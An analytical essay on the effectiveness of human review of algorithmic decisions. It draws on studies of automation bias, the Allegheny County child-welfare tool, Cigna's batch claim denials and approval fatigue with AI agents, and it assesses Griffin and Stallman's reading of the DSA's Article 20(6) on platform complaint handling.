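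On meaningful involvement, Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Part of Green's explanation, which the MABA-MABA trap also describes, is that people have to check software installed to outperform them. He traces this point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation" and adds that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one.

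His other objection is that human review makes it easier for officials to defend an algorithm they should not be using, even if the reviewers are good at the job. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to have it. The reviewer can also become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

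Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if evidence shows that it improves their decisions.

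Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to check an algorithm must also show that they can do it. He suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and continued monitoring once the system is running, for instance of whether overrides differ by race. He would also require the public or an elected body to approve the plan. His model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

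This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which seems right, since the agency chose the algorithm and has the data. It does less for the person who receives a wrong decision. A well-tested benefits algorithm approved by a city council can still refuse a claimant because someone mistyped her income, and she then needs a person to look at her file.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

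*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of experiment with practitioners that Green had called for. The researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version, which used gender and nationality among its inputs, strongly favored men and mildly favored Germans. A "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

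In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at twelve pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with advice which system it came from, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well.

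Professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The advice still changed their choices overall. Professionals working alone tended to favor women, while those with the fair system showed no gender preference and those with the generic system favored men. The generic system also pushed choices against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

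Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The individual choices fit that conclusion. Across the whole group, however, a slight influence on each choice was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias, and nobody watching a single recruiter would have noticed it. In the same experiment, taking gender out of the software removed the gender bias, but warning people about the software and leaving them free to override it did not.

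The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of the reviewers, because they saw only the characteristics the software had used and had nothing independent to check it against. They also had a financial reason to accept biased advice, because the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91 percent against 85 percent). That incentive may be realistic, though, since participants in follow-up interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarized the findings, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

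### The glitch in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favor of case-by-case review comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

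Some scores on the workers' screens were later found to be wrong because database queries had been returning zeros where there should have been data. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

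The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. They still declined to investigate about a third of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory.

The reviewers were particularly good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases displaying a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose recalculated score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low. The recalculated score is also a prediction, but home visits provide a partial check on it. In the same 11-to-15 range, the county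 offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases.

Workers investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that it labelled mandatory only because their scores were too high. Some of the mislabelled cases may have deserved an investigation for other reasons, but the nine-point gap is small, and an unnecessary investigation is hard on a family. Perhaps the workers were more afraid of missing an abused child than of investigating an innocent parent. The approval rule also made high scores harder to reject than low ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar imbalance in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had distorted sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offenses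 they were more likely to go along with those that were too lenient.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some plausible reasons why these workers did so much better than Green's evidence would predict, though they could not test them because they were looking back at a system already in use. The workers had information independent of the tool. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records, where the data that the tool had misread was still correct. They also had time to look, and experience, since the county had trained them to make these decisions before there was any score. Finally, they had the authority to contradict the tool, though sometimes only with a supervisor's agreement.

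Authority alone cannot explain the result, because the police in London and the recruiters in the Commission's experiment were also free to ignore the software. I think the most important difference is that the recruiters had no independent information.

The glitch was also unusually easy to catch, because the correct data was a few clicks away. If the inputs had been correct and the model had weighed them badly, opening the records would have helped much less. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that people are better at checking a classification, such as whether a picture contains a dog, than a forecast, such as whether a child will come to harm. Content moderation is largely classification. A moderator who knows the rule can decide whether a breast cancer photograph is allowed by looking at it and reading the caption, so Green's evidence about forecasts may understate what she can do. But she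 will not necessarily look, since pilots in automated cockpits also miss problems they could have seen.

Although the workers made good corrections, they apparently did not discover the glitch. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs. Each worker could see that a particular score looked wrong and treated that case accordingly, but the glitch kept producing wrong scores for other cases.

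### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk, and set out four conditions for it to be effective. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognize a risk and know what would avert it. She needs self-control, the ability to settle on an action and carry it out, which someone bored or exhausted often lacks. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

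On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, unlike a liability sponge. The four conditions come from philosophical argument and a reading of the psychology, and no experiment has shown how much of each is enough. They are still a useful supplement to the legal tests, because the definitions in California and Colorado deal mainly with authority and knowledge, roughly the first two conditions, and much less with whether the reviewer is alert or wants to find mistakes.

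Even well-meaning reviewers can have aims that interfere with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair hiring, a position similar to that of the recruiters in the Commission's experiment. Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who has to file a report each time she overrides the software may stop overriding it.

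Doctors at the health insurer Cigna had the power to change decisions but did not look at the cases. American insurance rules require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

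An algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches, according to an extract of the reporting in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said, as quoted in the trade publication Becker's (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

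Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system, PXDX, to speed up payment for routine screenings. A former official who helped conceive it told the reporters that his team had worried about a legal gray zone, but that the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

The figures come from internal records and measure time, so they do not show how many denials were wrong. A simple check of diagnosis codes might often be right. But the doctors were rubber-stamping the denials, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds and the reporters found that the system let doctors deny a claim without opening it. Appeals were unlikely to correct this, because the tests typically cost a few hundred dollars and former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

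### Where the person's answer counts

Another way to assess an arrangement is to ask which results the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this using oracle machines, an idea from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question to her counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different results, and the power to stop the machine does not count.

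One classification distinguishes three types of human involvement. In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries to the person, who can only let the process run or halt it. In endpoint action, it makes exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In involved interaction, it makes several queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and continues calculating between them. For example, a driver using a route planner is doing trivial monitoring if it offers one route to accept or reject, and endpoint action if it offers several routes and she picks one. If she works out the destination, timing and stops with the planner, that is involved interaction.

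A moderator who decides whether a flagged post stays up performs endpoint action. The reviewer under California's dismissal law, who can block the use of an output but has no say in the dismissal, seems closer to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 as requiring at least endpoint action. They treat SCHUFA as a case in which endpoint action had become trivial monitoring because banks almost always followed the score.

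One paper sorts failures into five categories based on whether they come from the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or pressure at work. The categories grew out of ethics consultations with startups between 2020 and 2022 and were compared with the literature. Trivial monitoring is especially prone to inattention and automation bias. Endpoint action depends on one judgment, so a confusing screen can spoil it. Involved interaction can fail through fatigue or confusion about who does what.

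Several of these failures occurred together in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had not needed to intervene for 19 minutes. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but it had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk and classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. She was inattentive, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. The legal liability nevertheless fell on her rather than on Uber.

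Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction, since each question lets the person see some of what the machine is doing and gives her a chance to correct it. They admit that the more the two exchange answers, the harder it becomes to trace a bad result to either of them. Their mathematics also establishes only how much a person can change. They do not assume that her answers are right, so more queries might mean more mistakes.

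Frequent requests for approval may also wear people out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, and ask the user to approve some of the steps. After enough requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as "approval fatigue". Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that over longer periods people lose the skills they need to oversee the agent. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate overseers and help them maintain their skills.

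Their position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own accounts, and some of this evidence is early. It makes the decline plausible but doesn't measure how many errors get through. It still raises a doubt about Allegheny County, where the workers had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves wondered whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well.

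Reviewing every decision can also be unpleasant. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong and looked there, or when they concentrated on borderline cases. These were design workshops that did not set out to measure how many errors each approach caught. Still, participants who were asked to review individual results moved toward studying the system on their own initiative.

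### How many errors are left after review

Reviewers can reduce the error rate by catching wrong decisions, and they can raise it by reversing correct ones. Let p be the error rate before review, c the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch and put right, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. The error rate after review is then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

As a hypothetical example, suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors and wrongly reverse 2 percent of the correct decisions. They fix 200 of the 500 errors, leaving 300, and add 190 by reversing correct decisions. The total is now 490, so reviewing all 10,000 decisions lowers the error rate from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

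The reviewers in this example are not especially careless. Their difficulty is that correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. With the same reviewers, the result depends heavily on how good the software was to begin with:

| Error rate before review | Error rate after review |
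|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 31% |

If the software is wrong only 1 percent of the time, these reviewers more than double the errors. The result might be worse in practice, since people pay less attention to a system that is usually right, and c would probably fall as the software improved. Review does much more good where errors are common. This supports reviewing borderline cases. It also supports reviewing contested decisions if the people who contest them are often right, although that would miss the errors that nobody contests.

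The formula counts every error equally, which may not be what a legislature wants. If the 10,000 decisions were refusals of unemployment benefits, the reviewers would have restored benefits to 200 people who were wrongly refused, but also granted them to 190 who did not qualify. Many people would consider that worthwhile, even though the error rate has hardly changed.

An organization also can't learn c and f by counting how often its reviewers disagree with the software. The reviewers in the example reversed 390 decisions, or 3.9 percent. A second team that caught 78 percent of the errors and never reversed a correct decision would also reverse 390, but it would leave 110 errors instead of 490. To find out which team it has, the organization would need someone to recheck a sample of decisions, including some the reviewers left alone.

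## Griffin and Stallman's argument for reviewing the system

In their Verfassungsblog article of February 2024, Griffin and Stallman argue that Article 20 of the DSA does not require a person to look at every complaint made to an online platform, and that such a requirement would do harm. They say qualified staff should mainly supervise the complaint-handling system as a whole, study samples of its decisions and correct its faults. They make a large exception for people who lose their accounts.

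Griffin and Stallman's argument is partly about what the DSA permits and partly about what would improve content moderation. A reader could agree that sampling would improve moderation and still think that the DSA requires a person to be involved in each complaint.

### What Article 20 gives a user

If a platform takes down someone's post, Article 20 lets her complain to the platform itself. According to Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, complaining is free, and she has six months from the day the platform informed her of the decision. The right covers restrictions on the visibility of content, accounts, earnings and use of the service, but not warning labels that the platform attaches to posts. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small firms are exempt, and so are services that store content without distributing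 it to the public.

The platform must consider complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". If a complaint shows that neither the law nor the platform's own rules justified the decision, the platform must reverse it. Either way, it must give the user a reasoned decision and tell her that she can also go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body or a court. Because the platform may have to reverse its decision, Husovec infers that it may at first only disable a disputed post and must keep it until the deadline for complaints has passed.

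Under Article 20(6), platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and must take these decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". Recital 58, the part of the DSA's preamble that explains Article 20, adds that complaint-handling systems should lead to "swift, non-discriminatory, non-arbitrary and fair outcomes" and be "subject to human review where automated means are used".

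The DSA does not require a person to approve the original removal, so Instagram's software could still have taken down the breast cancer photographs on its own. The dispute is about what must happen once the user objects.

### Supervising a decision and making it

Griffin and Stallman think a close reading of Article 20 suggests that it does not require moderators to review complaints, though they concede that such a requirement might seem the most natural reading. Their main evidence is the word "supervision". A supervisor answers for work that other people or software carry out. The drafters required staff to supervise the decisions rather than decide complaints themselves, which seems to leave room for a higher-level role.

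The difficulty is that Article 20(6) applies to "decisions" and does not mention a system. Husovec reads these as the reasoned decisions that the platform sends to individual complainants. If software rejects 10,000 complaints and a supervisor reads a monthly report about them, it is hard to argue that she supervised each rejection.

"Supervision" in Article 20(6) could mean either overseeing the system or reviewing each decision. A head chef supervises the dishes that leave her kitchen without tasting every one, and the article could mean supervision of that general sort. But a complaint is more like a dish that a customer has sent back, and most customers would expect the chef to look at that one.

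Griffin and Stallman's argument is harder to reconcile with the requirement that decisions not rest "solely" on automated means. The same word appears in Article 22 of the GDPR, where a decision is solely automated unless someone with authority and competence actually influences it. If "solely" means the same in the DSA, a rejection by software that nobody influenced is solely automated, even if staff carefully audit a sample of other complaints. Griffin and Stallman do not discuss this parallel with the GDPR.

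They could answer that the DSA cites the GDPR when it borrows from it. For example, its limits on targeted advertising expressly refer to the GDPR's definition of profiling. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, noted this in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). Article 20(6) contains no such reference. It also lacks the exceptions for contracts, consent and authorizing laws that the GDPR attaches to its prohibition. Applying the strict meaning to Article 20(6) would therefore give a platform rejecting a complaint about a hidden comment less freedom to automate than a bank refusing a loan, which seems odd.

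A platform whose qualified staff test the system, correct it and can halt it is arguably not relying "solely" on automated means, in the ordinary sense of the word. But not all human involvement can count. Griffin and Stallman observe that all moderation systems combine people and machines, since engineers design the software and people label its training data. If that were enough to satisfy Article 20(6), no platform could violate it, and courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that gives some of its words no effect. Staff would at least have to do something after launch that changes how the system decides complaints. Griffin and Stallman would presumably accept this, because everything they propose involves ongoing work.

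### Two ways to be "subject to human review"

Recital 58 seems to support Griffin and Stallman more. They point out that "subject to human review" describes the systems rather than the complaints, and conclude that people must review the complaint-handling system as a whole. They are right about the grammar, since according to the recital the systems should be accessible, lead to fair outcomes and be subject to human review.

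But "subject to review" can mean more than one thing when applied to a system. When lawyers call a licensing scheme subject to judicial review, they usually mean that someone refused a licence can ask a court to examine the refusal, not that a judge inspects the whole scheme once a year. Likewise, a complaint system subject to human review may be one in which people review the complaints. The phrase "where automated means are used" fits this sense a little better, because a platform may use software for some complaints and staff for others. The same recital provides that users should be able to contest decisions "easily and effectively".

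A recital also has less legal force than an article. Courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so if Article 20(6) clearly required a person to be involved in each complaint, Recital 58 could not remove that requirement. Griffin and Stallman can fairly answer that they are using the recital to resolve an ambiguity, which is what recitals are for. However, the recital is ambiguous in much the same way as the article. The wording permits their reading but gives little reason to prefer it, so their case depends heavily on what human review is supposed to achieve.

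### What the review is for

Recital 58 provides a right to contest decisions but gives no ultimate reason for it. Griffin and Stallman therefore take six of the roles that Crootof and colleagues describe and ask which of them matter in content moderation. They keep the role of correcting errors and bias, and the two roles that involve giving users reasons they can understand. They give little or no weight to preserving jobs, protecting dignity and assigning accountability.

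Griffin and Stallman call preserving jobs a very bad reason, and it is hard to disagree. Platforms outsource most moderation to countries with lower wages and weaker protections for workers. Moderators in richer countries are often migrants with few other options. The work is fast, stressful, closely monitored and badly paid, and some moderators look at disturbing material all day.

Because of the same conditions, Griffin and Stallman do not believe it serves human dignity if every user can demand that a poorly treated worker on the other side of the world glance at her post. Their objection is less persuasive when the reviewer has time to read what the user wrote and answer her, which is what they want for people who lose their accounts. They would probably reply that no platform is going to provide such a reviewer for every hidden comment, so the realistic alternative to a glance is no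 review at all. That prediction about what platforms will pay for may be true, but it does not show that users have no claim to anything better.

On accountability, Griffin and Stallman argue that the DSA already has rules on platforms' liability and puts platforms under the supervision of regulators. But accountability to a regulator is different from a remedy for the user, which Article 20 exists largely to provide. If a platform wrongly removes a small shop's page, a regulator may eventually fine the platform for handling complaints badly, but the owner still won't have her page back.

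Software can also restore a page, and a user can take a rejected complaint to an outside body or to court. The outside bodies are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because their decisions don't effectively bind platforms, which, as Husovec explains, only face pressure to follow them. If the software that made the original decision also handles the complaint, it will probably repeat its mistake. The Instagram filter that failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" on an image would have failed again. A different model, or one that takes the user's explanation into account, might recognize them, but the platform would have to show that it does.

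The list of six roles omits the backstop, a person who can shut down a malfunctioning system, even though that role would have helped Griffin and Stallman's argument most.

### Too many decisions and overworked reviewers

Griffin and Stallman consider it impractical for people to review every contested decision. They mention that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. For appeals, they rely on Evelyn Douek, who writes that reviewing even the minority of decisions that users appeal would require an "impractically large workforce". Her 2022 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators should focus on how platforms design their moderation systems instead of treating moderation as a long series of small court cases.

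YouTube's totals are not very informative here, because they count all removals and Article 20 applies only to decisions that users contest. Douek's claim is about contested decisions, but it can't hold for every platform and every kind of decision. Article 20 also applies to medium-sized platforms, and one with a few hundred complaints a week could have someone read them all.

Griffin and Stallman also expect moderators to review decisions poorly. They note that Facebook already had about 15,000 moderators worldwide, who worked to quotas and followed rigid procedures that left no time for nuance. People tend to defer to software as well, so giving moderators more cases would produce more rubber-stamping rather than better decisions.

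Most of the evidence on case-by-case review supports Griffin and Stallman, but complaints are a relatively favorable case for human reviewers. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did well partly because they had information that the risk score did not use. A complaint can similarly give a reviewer information that the automated system did not use, because the user can explain what the post meant. Mistakes are also likely to be more common among contested decisions than among removals in general, and review does the most good where mistakes are common. None of this helps a moderator who has no time to read the complaint, but the obstacle then is the quota, which a platform can change, and not an inability to judge posts.

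Griffin and Stallman also argue that if lawmakers had meant Article 20 to depend on a huge workforce, it would be remarkable that the DSA contains almost nothing about the workers' pay, conditions, qualifications or training. It only refers to qualified staff and sets some transparency requirements for very large platforms. This omission is weak evidence of what the lawmakers intended, because laws often require a result and leave the staffing to the company. It is a better reason to worry about how platforms would comply. A platform that must assign a person to every complaint, but can choose how little to pay reviewers and how many complaints each one handles, has an incentive to keep each review very brief.

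They also doubt that complaint decisions could form a consistent body of precedent. Content varies too much and platforms keep revising their rules, so even an independent reviewer who tried to follow her own past decisions would often have to depart from them. They cite the Oversight Board as an example of the limits of such review. Research on the Board has shown that taking away a platform's choice of cases still leaves a lot of room to tailor the reasoning and outcomes so that they have little effect.

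This is a good argument against expecting complaints to fix the rules. It has little bearing on a complainant who wants her post back, whether or not the decision sets a precedent. Douek's article is open to a similar reply when someone uses it to interpret the DSA. It is about how governments should regulate moderation, and the EU has already chosen to give individual users a right to complain. Griffin and Stallman accept that this approach "is now entrenched in European law". They therefore have to answer that lawmakers entrenched a right to have a complaint decided properly, though not necessarily by a person.

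### What they would have platforms do

Griffin and Stallman propose that policy experts review statistically representative samples of decisions. A smaller group of better-trained, better-paid moderators would carefully evaluate a subset of decisions and give detailed feedback. They think this has become more practical because recent advances in AI rely increasingly on small amounts of high-quality data, which well-qualified people select or even write. A few hundred careful judgments may therefore improve a system more than a very large number of hasty ones.

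The same approach would work differently for copy-detection software such as YouTube's ContentID, which compares uploads with reference files that rightsholders have supplied. If someone registers a recording that is free for anyone to use, ContentID will flag every video that contains it, and reviewers who handle complaints individually will clear the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who finds the bad reference file can remove the cause. Griffin and Stallman would rather have people look for such faults in the process than correct the errors one at a time.

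Sampling could help users who never complained. If platforms must keep disabled posts for six months, as Husovec infers, staff who discover a fault could restore all the recent posts it affected. Article 20 does not clearly require platforms to do this, since the duty to reverse a decision arises from a complaint.

Reviewers can correct a system only if they can tell why it flagged something. Griffin and Stallman therefore propose "bilateral explainability", in which the system gives reviewers meaningful information about its logic and their feedback improves its later decisions. If software confuses news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, for example, a reviewer could identify the characteristics that distinguish them. They would build this skill into the requirement that staff be "appropriately qualified", so that reviewers could help turn a policy judgment into something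 a machine can apply. The Instagram user needed a reviewer with different skills, who could read Portuguese and apply the nudity rule.

Griffin and Stallman name giving users intelligible reasons as one of the main purposes of human review, but in this proposal the system and the reviewer give explanations only to each other. A platform that understands its own system can better explain its decisions, and Article 20 separately requires a reasoned decision on each complaint. Still, Griffin and Stallman's proposals do much more to reduce errors than to give users reasons, at least for users who keep their accounts.

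They also want expert staff to direct people and computing power to current threats, such as political misinformation before a close election or vaccine misinformation during a pandemic. These staff would also watch for "coordinated flagging" (groups of users reporting content together to get it removed) and for manipulation of the complaint system itself. This is probably their least controversial proposal. An analyst who looks at all the complaints can tell when 5,000 of them come from the same campaign, which a moderator reading a single complaint cannot easily do.

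### People who lose an account

Griffin and Stallman also argue that human scrutiny should be proportionate to the stakes. Someone who loses a whole account can lose income, reputation and contact with other people. They suggest that, in general, anyone who would completely lose access to a platform should be able to appeal to a human customer service representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. The representative should do more than glance at the decision, and the user should be able to communicate with her meaningfully. If machine learning caused a wrongful removal, she should make sure the system learns from it, which could mean finding and relabelling the training examples that contributed to the error.

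Griffin and Stallman would therefore keep people involved in individual cases. Under their proposal, most users who lose an account would get more human attention than a quick look by an overworked moderator.

This exception is hard to derive from Article 20(6) of the DSA, which uses the same words for a closed account and a hidden comment. The same standard should therefore apply to both, whether that is review by a person or supervision of the system. Husovec, citing Douek, agrees "to a limited extent" that the DSA should adjust the strength of users' procedural rights to the severity of the intervention. He presents this as something the DSA should do, which suggests that it does not clearly do so now.

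A better basis might be the duty to handle complaints in a "diligent" manner. The care this requires plausibly depends on what the user stands to lose, so an automated reply might be diligent for a complaint about a comment but not for one about an account the user needs for work. Griffin and Stallman do not make this argument, but it would let them keep their exception without giving Article 20(6) two meanings.

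Griffin and Stallman may also be wrong to list demonetization, which stops a user from earning money from her content, among the decisions that need less thorough review. Husovec's examples of decisions that might deserve highly structured procedures include both account terminations and disputes over monetization. His grouping seems better, because someone who lives on the income from her videos may be hurt more by losing that income than most people are by losing an account they seldom use.

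### Other readings of Article 20(6)

Other scholars also find Article 20(6) flexible, but not necessarily in the way Griffin and Stallman need. Ortolani (2023) reads it as allowing arrangements ranging from qualified human moderators to a court-like body such as the Oversight Board. These arrangements differ in who the reviewers are and how formal their procedure is, but people decide individual cases at both ends of the range. This reading therefore gives only modest support to a system in which nobody reads most complaints.

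Barral Martínez, also writing in 2023, worries that a right to human review of every moderation decision would take so much money and labor that it could defeat the purpose of automation. This is a strong objection to reviewing all of the billions of original decisions, but a weaker one to reviewing complaints, which are a fraction of that number. A lawmaker could sensibly let software make the original decisions because people are available to review them afterwards. The Council of Europe and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression have stressed that social media companies should make human review of moderation decisions possible.

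Husovec takes a position between Griffin and Stallman's reading and a duty to have a person decide each complaint. He notes that people must oversee the reasoned decisions on complaints, but not the original restrictions, and concludes that complainants must at least receive "a proper response" to their objections. If the Instagram user had objected that her photographs were about breast cancer, a reply that merely repeated the nudity rule would not meet this standard. The platform would have to say whether the exception for breast cancer awareness applied and, if not, why not.

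Husovec does not say that a person must write the response. A program could draft a reply that addresses the objection, and a platform might argue that general oversight by qualified staff is enough. His reading is therefore compatible with much of what Griffin and Stallman propose. Their reading leaves it unclear what a complainant could point to if the platform handled her complaint badly, since she cannot see how well the system works on average. Husovec's reading lets her compare the answer with her objection, and auditors could do the same for a sample of complaints.

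He also thinks that codes of conduct may eventually specify the qualifications of the people who handle complaints and the conditions under which they make decisions. Rules on qualifications would address part of Griffin and Stallman's concern about the workforce without changing who looks at a complaint.

### What data protection law adds

The EDPB's draft guidelines of September 2025 deal with Article 20 only briefly. The EDPB says it does not aim to interpret the DSA as such, which is a task for the European Commission, national regulators and the courts. It welcomes the requirement of supervision by qualified staff and repeats its wording, but does not say whether staff must look at each complaint.

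The complaint mechanism in Article 20 of the DSA does not affect users' rights under the GDPR. So even if Griffin and Stallman are right about the DSA, some users may have a claim to human involvement under the GDPR.

According to the draft, removing allegedly illegal content could in some cases affect a user significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The EDPB also applied the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment to moderators. Under that reasoning, a platform could not avoid Article 22 by having moderators approve whatever the software flags, which is the practice Griffin and Stallman fear.

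If Article 22 applies, the platform has to rely on the exception for laws that authorize automated decisions and contain suitable safeguards. In the draft, the EDPB treated the DSA's procedure for reporting illegal content as such a law. Some respondents to the public consultation nevertheless objected to applying Article 22 to automated removals. The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses, more than half from companies and business associations.

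The EDPB adopted the final *Guidelines 3/2025* (2026) on September 17, 2026. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB explains that it now recognizes content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, and that the DSA provides the suitable safeguards required by the exception for such matters. It refers to a rule that platforms must tell people when they use automation to process reports of illegal content.

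This makes it easier for platforms to automate removals, as Griffin and Stallman think they must. It could also make it harder to read Article 20(6) narrowly. If the DSA authorizes automated decisions because it protects users well enough, the human role in complaints is an important part of that protection. If software closed someone's account and then rejected her complaint, she could argue that she never received that safeguard. A platform would answer that the GDPR does not specify which safeguards a law authorizing automated decisions must contain, and that notice, reasons, a complaint procedure and outside dispute settlement are together enough. That answer is stronger when the platform has hidden a comment than when it has closed an account. Data protection law may therefore give Griffin and Stallman's exception the legal basis it lacks in the wording of Article 20(6).

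### The cheaper half of the proposal

If a court or the Commission adopted Griffin and Stallman's reading, platforms could stop having people review most complaints. It is much less certain that platforms would have to do what Griffin and Stallman recommend in return, because Article 20 does not mention representative samples, explanations for reviewers, better pay or customer service representatives. A platform could save money by dismissing most of its complaint handlers, appoint a few qualified supervisors with a dashboard, and claim to comply without making the changes that improve decisions.

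Griffin and Stallman could reply that a platform is not handling complaints diligently if it doesn't measure its mistakes, and that staff are not really supervising a system they cannot understand or change. Both arguments are reasonable, but a regulator would have to accept them and turn them into concrete requirements.

The Commission could consider this in its evaluation of the DSA. On December 4, 2026, it opened a call for evidence for the evaluation, which covers internal complaint-handling systems among other matters, according to the Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Responses are due by January 22, 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

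## How platforms have handled complaints under the Digital Services Act

Very large platforms have had to comply with Article 20(6) since August 2023, although it is still unsettled whether a person must review each complaint. Published audits of X and YouTube indicate that both companies had people review individual complaints, so neither seems to have relied on Griffin and Stallman's argument that supervising the system is enough. The audits contain very little information about how carefully those people reviewed the complaints.

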